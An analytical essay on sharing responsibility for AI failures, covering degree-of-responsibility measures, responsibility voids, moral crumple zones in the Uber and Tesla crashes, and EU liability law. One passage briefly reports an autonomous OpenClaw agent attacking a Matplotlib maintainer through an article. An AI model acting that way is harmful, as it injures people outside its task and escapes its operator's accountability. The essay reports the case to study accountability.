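When several organisations contributed to a harm, it is natural to ask how responsible each one was. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a number. Take one contributor's act and count the fewest other things that would have had to be different before that act became decisive, meaning that changing it would have changed the outcome. Call this count *k*. The contributor's degree of responsibility is

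1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

or zero if the act was not a cause of the outcome at all.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5. Any one of the six could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before any one of the remaining six could change the result alone. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

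Suppose that a developer, an integrator and an operator each check an update, and all three miss the same error. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each one's responsibility depends on how many objections it would have taken to stop the update, so it is not necessarily a third.

| Objections needed to stop the update | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each organisation's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 |
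| Two of the three | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 |

If any one of the three organisations could have stopped the update, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and adding a fourth with the same power would not lower it. The fact that the others also missed the problem partly excuses an organisation only if its objection alone would not have stopped the update.

The numbers are different when the checks work. Suppose that any one objection is enough and all three organisations catch the error. Each objection would have made a difference only if the other two organisations had missed the error, so each organisation's degree of responsibility for the good outcome is only 1/3. Chockler and Halpern note that engineers want low degrees because they mean the system can survive a failure. But low degrees also make each check look dispensable. A manager who wants to save money can truthfully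 say that the firm's own check has never made a difference, and so can the managers at the other two firms.

### What the measure leaves out

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame* that does. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility the actor would have in each situation the actor thought possible, weighted by how likely the actor thought each situation was. For example, in a firing squad of ten, one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

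The same calculation shows how relying on others affects blame. Suppose one update in ten contains a serious error, any one organisation can stop an update, and the integrator skips a check that would have caught the error. It believes that the developer and the operator each catch half of all errors, independently of each other. By its own estimate, the chance that skipping the check leads to harm is

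0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

and its degree of responsibility would be 1 if that happened, so its degree of blame is 0.025. If the other two were in fact relying on the integrator and not checking at all, and it should have known this, the figure rises to 0.1. The definition works with either set of beliefs, so somebody still has to decide whether to judge the integrator by what it believed or by what it should have known.

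Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternatives out of their definition of responsibility, though they say both seem necessary for moral judgments. Under that definition, an operator who missed the error after an hour's careful work has the same degree of responsibility as one who signed without looking.

The degrees of responsibility are also not shares of a total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that they don't behave like probabilities, and three organisations can each have a degree of 1, which adds up to 3. A court would therefore need another method to divide €300,000 in damages among them.

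Finally, the degree of responsibility depends on the choice of model. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. In a model that records only who threw, each child has a degree of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. Similarly, if two suppliers each sent a faulty update that would have crashed the operator's system, the one whose update arrived second could argue for a model that includes arrival times, though the operator may have the only reliable record of them.

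### When a shared outcome leaves nobody responsible

Causing a harm isn't enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, set three conditions:

- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- What the person did was a cause of the outcome. More exactly, it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were all present and together enough to bring the outcome about.
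- The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

If everyone involved fails at least one of these conditions, nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void. In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Both contributed to the failure, but neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for it.

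A vendor and a bank that must switch to a new data format on the same night could fail in this way if they couldn't reach each other. But they could probably have agreed on a date the week before, just as the friends could have agreed on a place. If the analysis starts earlier, the apparent responsibility void may be an ordinary failure to plan.

Voting can also seem to leave no one responsible for an outcome. Suppose three companies agree to launch a product if each of three questions gets a yes from most of them.

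| | Are the data good? | Is the model accurate? | Are the staff ready? | Does this company want to launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrator | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each question gets a yes by two votes to one, so the product launches even though all three companies think it shouldn't. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a similar vote over a pay cut and notes that every voter can cite a consistent record as a defence. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that in cases like this the group can be responsible even though none of its members is.

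Braham and van Hees reply that the companies can be responsible, because any one of them could have blocked the launch by answering no to one more question. Responsibility disappears only if voting insincerely would have been wrong. A real developer that thinks the data are bad can usually also refuse to take part, which is more honest.

Braham and van Hees have become less dismissive of responsibility voids over time. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) they called claims of this kind "too quick", and in 2011 they argued that voids are unlikely when committees make decisions. In *Voids or Fragmentation* they say that those arguments are not very convincing outside committees. One kind of void arises when everyone has a justified but false belief about the situation. Companies that can't see past their accountability horizons will often have such beliefs, so this kind of void is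 probably more common in supply chains than in committees.

Their main result is a theorem about three things one might want from any way of making decisions together:

1. No dictator: nobody can force whichever outcome they like.
2. No voids: for every feature of the outcome, at least one person is responsible.
3. No fragmentation: everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

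Braham and van Hees prove that no procedure can guarantee all three. Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee whose vote is tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie until the chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. Alice and Ben work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the choice of field but not for the fact that a man got the job. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the fact that a man got the job but not for the choice of field. Only the chair, who voted for Ben, is responsible for both.

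Braham and van Hees reject both letting one party dictate the outcome and leaving a void, where nobody is responsible. They conclude that we have to accept fragmentation, where different parties are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. Divided control over AI produces a lot of fragmentation. When a bank's AI system blocks the card of a customer with a foreign name, the developer may be responsible for the model's poor accuracy on foreign names and the bank for a strict cut-off, but the customer only knows that her card doesn't work. Braham and van Hees think fragmentation is often harmless because it reflects what different people did. However, it makes it hard for outsiders to see who should answer for how much, and each party can dispute the importance of its own part.

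The theorem shows that every shared procedure can produce a void or fragmentation in some situation, but not how often this happens. It also covers only responsibility held by individual people. If a company can itself be responsible, some voids among its employees may disappear.

### Whether some arrangements make accountability impossible

In August 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that some combinations of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unattainable, however hard everyone tries, unless the combination itself changes. This claim is stronger than those in most earlier work, which treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. They reason that being accountable is a status that institutions give, much like being a company director, so if nobody in an arrangement can fill that role, there is nobody to hold to account.

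A study of 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals identified 20 conditions that cause responsibility to disappear. Some are familiar, such as accountability that spreads across several organisations, or a formally responsible person who has no authority to intervene. One of the two conditions found only in the interviews is that many people who build AI systems don't know which accountability standards apply to them.

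Nguyen and colleagues turned each of the 20 conditions into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer. They found 17 of the conditions in that case. The three they did not find were people deferring too much to the software, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and pressure to put profit first.

The method is a reasonable way to collect conditions that researchers and practitioners worry about, but it can't show how common they are, and Nguyen and colleagues say that their counts of passages don't measure prevalence. They found the papers by searching for forms of the word "unaccountable", which favours writers who already think that accountability is failing. They had done the interviews for a broader project, and one author coded all 27, although the team discussed the codes regularly.

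Interviews also can't establish that something is impossible. An engineering manager who can't imagine how to jail an algorithm is right, but this doesn't show that nobody else could be held accountable for what the algorithm did.

The score of 17 out of 20 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The answers came from three public sources about one system, OpenClaw, which Nguyen and colleagues chose partly because it was so autonomous. Three of the questions are, in effect, whether the AI is a legal person, whether it resembles a human being, and whether it can understand consequences. Any AI system today would fail all three, including a carefully supervised hospital tool. Four other answers cite OpenClaw's free-software licence, a standard text that many harmless programs also use. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trying the questions on a tightly regulated system, which would show whether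 they can distinguish good arrangements from bad ones.

They also qualify the word "impossible". Some conditions can be changed with existing measures, such as naming who is responsible inside a firm. Most would require new rules or different incentives, which are possible but contested. No reform could change others, such as an AI system's inability to feel punishment or remorse. They accept that even in those cases, the law could make people liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems.

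With those qualifications, the OpenClaw case looks like a failure of tracing and enforcement, and doesn't show that responsibility had disappeared. The agent couldn't answer for its article, but its operator could have done so from the start, and a complete record would have identified the operator.

The questions are probably most useful before a system is used. A bank could ask its vendor whether it is clear which organisation is accountable when several are involved, and whether the person named has the authority to stop the system. The bank can refuse to sign the contract if either answer is no.

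### Taking on responsibility in advance

The gap argument depends on whether anyone controlled and could foresee a particular error. An organisation can remove the need to find such a person by agreeing beforehand to answer for a type of error, whoever makes it. Parents answer for their young children in this way, as ministers do for their departments.

Thompson proposes something similar for governments. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works. The organisation should then appoint named overseers to watch for such faults and correct them or recommend changes. If the same failure happens again, everyone will know whom to ask, even if dozens of people contributed. Thompson admits that it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more people, but the overseers would have precisely defined jobs.

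In the faulty update example, the vendor could name a manager who approves every release, and the bank could name an officer who is told about each release beforehand and can suspend refusals. Their contract could also make the vendor responsible for any wrongful refusals in the first 24 hours after an update. Staff could then help customers on the night of the failure without first working out whose error it was.

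This gives the victim someone who must explain what happened and put things right. It is also fair to the organisation, provided the organisation accepted the role knowingly and was paid for it. It doesn't prove that anyone deserves blame for an unforeseeable error, so it doesn't refute Matthias's argument in the rare cases that fit it.

A badly designed role is unfair and mainly provides someone to blame. Porter and colleagues suggest that a role should be clearly described, suit the context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the holder's other duties. A bank analyst whose job is to prevent every wrongful refusal can't achieve it, because each decision takes 200 milliseconds. An engineer who must both meet a launch date and guarantee safety has conflicting duties.

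Powerful companies may also decline the role or push it onto weaker partners. Matthias seems to have come to see this as the main problem. Nearly twenty years after his paper, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Assigning roles in advance is harder when nobody knows who will take part. The school's assistant found its purchasing agent in a directory mid-task, so no contract could have named the two companies' overseers for that order. The role would have to go to whichever company lets its agent choose partners. When rivals own the systems, someone with authority over both has to assign the roles, as regulators do for stock exchanges. Two navies in a disputed strait have no such authority above them, so each could promise to answer for its own boats and still deny that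 its boat started the fight.

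## Why blame falls on the person nearest the error

When no organisation has agreed in advance to answer for an error, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares that person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation rather than the human.

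### How the blame gets there

The last person involved in an accident is easy to see. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators shut off emergency cooling pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed "Human Error". The operators had made mistakes, but the control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level, so they relied on the level in another tank, which was misleading.

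The person nearest the error also usually has a formal duty to step in, so any harm looks like a failure of that duty. US aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft even when the autopilot flies most of the way. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot has formally failed. Elish applies this to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. News reports led with the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

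Finally, an operator has less power to contest the story than the organisations behind the system, which have press offices, lawyers and most of the records. Early coverage of Three Mile Island drew on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator.

The person nearest the error isn't always blamed. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The public also didn't hear about the overdoses for nearly two years, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones form most easily right after a well-publicised accident.

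She picked these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Calling someone a moral crumple zone also requires an estimate of how much control that person had, which outsiders can rarely make. A fatal crash in Arizona is an exception because the car recorded almost everything.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

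| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software planned to steer around an unknown object partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
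| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

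Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely by decelerating at no more than 7 metres per second squared.

That choice probably mattered a great deal. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have reached her at

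√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. It hit her at 39 mph. (Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true figure would have been somewhat higher than 18.)

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes, like the pilots over Überlingen, had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found on a closed course that the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed sharply. By December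 2018, Uber and Volvo had solved both technical problems.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. She looked down about six seconds before it and up about one second before it. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her phone throughout. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a second phone while the programme played on the passenger seat.

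*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. According to the NTSB, a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times. Uber had originally put two people in each car, but about five months before the crash it cut this to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, so it knew about the risk.

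### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB looks for causes and, by regulation, does not assign blame. It listed many more causes than there were people charged.

| Whom the NTSB named | What it found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: she failed to monitor the road and the system because of her phone | A felony conviction and three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Contributing: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and too little done about complacency | No criminal charges; a settlement with Herzberg's family and the end of its Arizona tests |
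| Herzberg | Contributing: she crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | She died |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributing: insufficient oversight of testing | A recommendation to vet companies' safety plans before tests |

Prosecutors cleared Uber before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a March 2019 letter, that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. The NTSB adopted its report eight months after Polk's letter. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment.

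At Vasquez's sentencing, the prosecutor said that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had left her alone in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She could have prevented the death, and she broke a rule she knew about. Elish's article, published before the final report, left open whether she had been looking at the system's monitoring screen, but the log showed that she hadn't touched it. But the managers who removed the second person and left the Volvo's braking off also had control, over every car and for months. If either an attentive driver or the Volvo's braking alone would have saved Herzberg, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each failure a degree of responsibility of 1. Her guilt therefore doesn't reduce Uber's, and she looks like a crumple zone mainly because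 only she was punished.

### The Tesla verdict

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, which a criminal court doesn't do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

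McGee settled separately, and the plaintiffs took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

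Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement according to Electrek (2026), asked the judge to throw out the verdict. It objected, among other things, to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also urged the court that month to set the verdict aside, and it lists the appeal as pending.

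The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a share of fault only compares one party's contribution with another's. Punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, and a company with a third of the fault may have behaved very badly. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would justify removing the award if the appeals court agrees.

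The two crashes had a similar immediate cause, since both drivers were looking at or for a phone. The companies' legal outcomes differed partly because Herzberg's family settled, so no jury decided Uber's share of the fault. Even in the Tesla case, the jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as the company.

### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second one who could override it, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both did, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too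 lenient towards faulty automated cars. The $200 million award against Tesla suggests that real juries aren't always lenient, although that jury had heard weeks of evidence rather than a short story.

People do blame companies as well as users. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran three studies with 1,153 participants. The more unfair or harmful an AI system's decision seemed, the more people blamed the system's designers and users, while their blame for the machine hardly changed. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed anyone.

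A person who overrules an AI system risks greater blame if the system turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. That rose by about 17 percentage points, to 72.9 per cent, when an AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient, which was not a statistically clear improvement for the radiologist over working without AI. The participants judged only the radiologist, so the study doesn't show how they would have treated the AI's developer.

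These are all reactions to written scenarios. They suggest that the public is readier to excuse a machine when a human also made a mistake, rather than simply blaming the nearest human. In most systems with a human supervisor, a serious error means that the supervisor made a mistake too.

### Workers who defend decisions they didn't make

Most blame at work never reaches a court. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about AI systems they used regularly. The six doctors could overrule their systems and made the final decisions themselves. The five bank employees could not overrule the software that approved or refused each loan, but they had to tell the customer the result. One said of the customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

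The researchers call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". The bankers often couldn't say why two similar applicants had received different answers. Some noticed when the software had missed something important, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but they could do little to record the exception or change the result.

The five people whose systems assigned or guided their work could overrule the software, but doing so was risky. A recruiting director said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The radiologist experiment suggests that this fear is reasonable.

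Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which the worker still answers for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI system. They can't tell from their sample how widespread it is. Each arrangement also came from a different kind of work, so some of the differences may reflect banking or medicine more than AI. A larger field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology apparently found the same duty to "communicate, justify, and defend" AI decisions, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026).

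The bankers wanted reasons they could pass on to customers and a way to tell them what would change the decision. Better explanations would help customers, but an employee who can explain a bad refusal and can't correct it is still a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a decision they don't control.

### Whether a named person makes a system safer

Many experts nevertheless want a particular person to answer for each AI system. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 of them whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72 per cent agreed. According to SmarterArticles, the resulting article advises firms to "Name a human accountable for every decision" and to hold developers and operators responsible for the whole system. SmarterArticles objects that firms may do only the first, because naming someone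 is much easier than establishing shared responsibility.

There are good reasons to name one person who must answer for the system. Two overseers are then less likely to leave the job to each other, as Gaube and colleagues feared. People also take more care when they expect questions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that volunteers using an automated aid made fewer errors of over-reliance when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A named person also gives staff someone to warn before anything goes wrong.

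The Tempe crash supports this view more than it may seem to. Uber had a named human in the car, which didn't save Herzberg, but it had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, did that job while also running the tests. After the crash, Uber created an independent safety department under experienced staff, put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when a driver looked away. A safety manager with the power to insist on these measures in 2017 might have prevented the death. A more frightened driver would still have had to spend hours watching a machine that rarely made mistakes.

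UK financial regulation is meant to put responsibility at that higher level. Since 2016 banks have had to give named senior managers written responsibilities for parts of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company, SABIS, had built and run, and many of them were locked out of their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly supervised SABIS, which was his responsibility even though SABIS ran the system.

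Holding a senior manager accountable is much fairer than punishing whoever was on the help desk that morning. That doesn't prove the rules make banks safer, and a senior manager can also take the blame for a failure the board caused by setting an impossible launch date.

The difference lies in what the named person can do, how long they have and what they know.

| | Authority | Time | Information |
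|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Could take the wheel, but not restore the second person or the Volvo's braking | Two to four seconds, if she was watching | No alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| The bank employees | Little or none over the loan decision | Usually enough | Often just a refusal |
| What a named person needs | Power to stop the system and refuse an update without asking permission | Enough for the check and any wait for another firm's answer | Error patterns, disabled safeguards and what the supplier has not tested |

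Authority over an AI system can require money as well as a title. A manager who is allowed to halt a system but loses a bonus each time will hesitate. A manager who can demand a supplier's test records also needs staff who can understand them. A firm could check whether the authority is real by asking how often the named person has stopped or delayed the system, and what happened to them afterwards.

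For decisions as fast as the card refusal, the bank should name whoever sets the cut-off and can suspend refusals, not the employee who takes the customer's call. (Some legislatures have applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars and protect their users from prosecution for how the car drives.)

When several firms share a system, there may be nobody with enough authority over all of it. The bank's manager can halt refusals and the vendor's can withhold an update, but neither can give orders to the other's staff. Their contract has to specify which of them may act alone when they disagree, and how quickly each must answer the other's questions.

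## How the law divides liability for an error

A contract can settle which firm may halt a shared AI system, but a person harmed by the system usually hasn't signed the contract. The law determines what that person can claim and from whom.

### Four rules for one loss

Suppose an error in an AI system costs a customer 100. A court finds the developer 60 per cent at fault, the integrator 30 per cent and the operator 10 per cent. By then the developer is insolvent and can pay nothing.

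| Rule | Integrator pays | Operator pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party answers for everything (here the operator) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Each party pays its share | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Any party can be made to pay the whole | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Liability follows fault | 30 or 75 | 10 or 25 | 40 or 100, but nothing if she can't prove fault |

Making one party fully liable is the simplest rule for the victim, but it works only if that party can pay. If the law had made the developer liable instead of the operator, she would have received nothing.

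Under proportional shares, each firm owes only its percentage, so the victim loses 60 if the developer is insolvent. Joint and several liability puts that risk on the other firms. The victim can collect the whole 100 from either solvent firm, which can then claim a contribution from the other. If they split the missing 60 in proportion to their fault, as in the table, the integrator pays 45 more and the operator 15 more.

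Fault-based liability decides who has to pay at all, so courts combine it with one of the two sharing rules. The victim must prove that a firm was careless. A well-known test, from a 1947 US case about a drifting barge, is whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. The alternative is strict liability, under which a firm pays for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful.

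Many legal systems mix these rules. In California, defendants who share fault are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but owe only their own share for pain and suffering. If 30 of the 100 were for pain and suffering, the victim would receive 70 + 12 = 82. Florida mostly uses proportional shares, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

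### What each rule does to incentives

When every firm is solvent and the victim can find them all, proportional shares and joint and several liability produce the same final bills of 60, 30 and 10. They differ when a firm can't pay. Under proportional shares, an integrator loses nothing by choosing a developer that would go bankrupt after a serious error. Under joint and several liability, the integrator has a reason to choose a careful supplier with good insurance. But a firm with little fault can then face a very large bill, and victims have a reason to sue whichever firm is richest.

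No liability rule does much to deter a firm that can't pay. A developer with assets of 10 has at most 10 to lose, whether it owes 60 or 100. Lawmakers therefore often require insurance or check a firm's finances beforehand.

Making one party liable for all the harm from an error gives that party a strong reason to take care. This works well if that party can prevent most of the harm itself or use its contracts to make the others careful. Otherwise, the others may take less care. For example, an operator might stop checking outputs if the developer bears all the losses.

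In the earlier example, fault-based liability can lead both firms to take care, which no fixed split of the losses could do. The developer's tests cost 60 a year and prevented losses of 100, while the operator's checks cost 45 and prevented a different 100. Suppose a firm that skips its safeguard must pay for the losses the safeguard would have prevented. The developer would rather spend 60 than owe 100, and the operator would rather spend 45 than owe 100, so together they gain the full 95.

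This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which assumes that nobody can observe what each team member did. A court that decides on fault has to find that out. If it can't get the developer's test records, the advantage disappears. Victims also bear any harm that firms cause despite taking care.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Regulators can fine a company for breaking them, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

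Its heaviest duties fall on the "provider" of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. That is often the integrator and not the company that trained the underlying model. (The Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so the software that refused the bicycle payment would probably escape these duties.)

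Developers of general-purpose models must document them and inform the companies that build on them. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A developer can describe known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the operator to carry out. Article 26 requires the operator to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This division of duties is quite close to how firms divide control, but neither article sets a deadline for the provider to answer an operator's questions, so a reviewer could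 still wait too long for an answer.

The operator must also follow the provider's instructions, check the quality of its input data, monitor the system and keep logs. Reed and colleagues read most of these as duties to take care rather than guarantees against harm, but they consider the duty to suspend a system that seems risky to be absolute. They also worry that such detailed rules encourage box-ticking, because a regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests without judging whether the tests made anyone safer.

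An operator can become a provider in three ways under Article 25:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants could take on a provider's duties for a model it did not train. The original provider must then give the bank the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly said, perhaps in a single sentence of its usage policy, that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

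Article 14 and the other duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Compensation under the EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives people harmed by defective products a right to compensation, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products first supplied or put into use in the EU from 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

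Liability is strict. The victim has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness.

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump that uses another company's dosing model. An update to the model makes the pump deliver too much insulin, a clinic nurse overlooks the warning, and the patient is hospitalised. The patient can claim the whole loss from either the pump's maker or the model's developer. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what either company owes, although a mistake by the patient could. If the developer is insolvent, the pump maker pays everything. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too.

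The clinic isn't liable under the directive merely for using the pump. The patient would have to bring a separate claim against it under national law and normally show that its staff were careless.

The directive also makes the patient's case easier to prove:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court can protect trade secrets while doing so.
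2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

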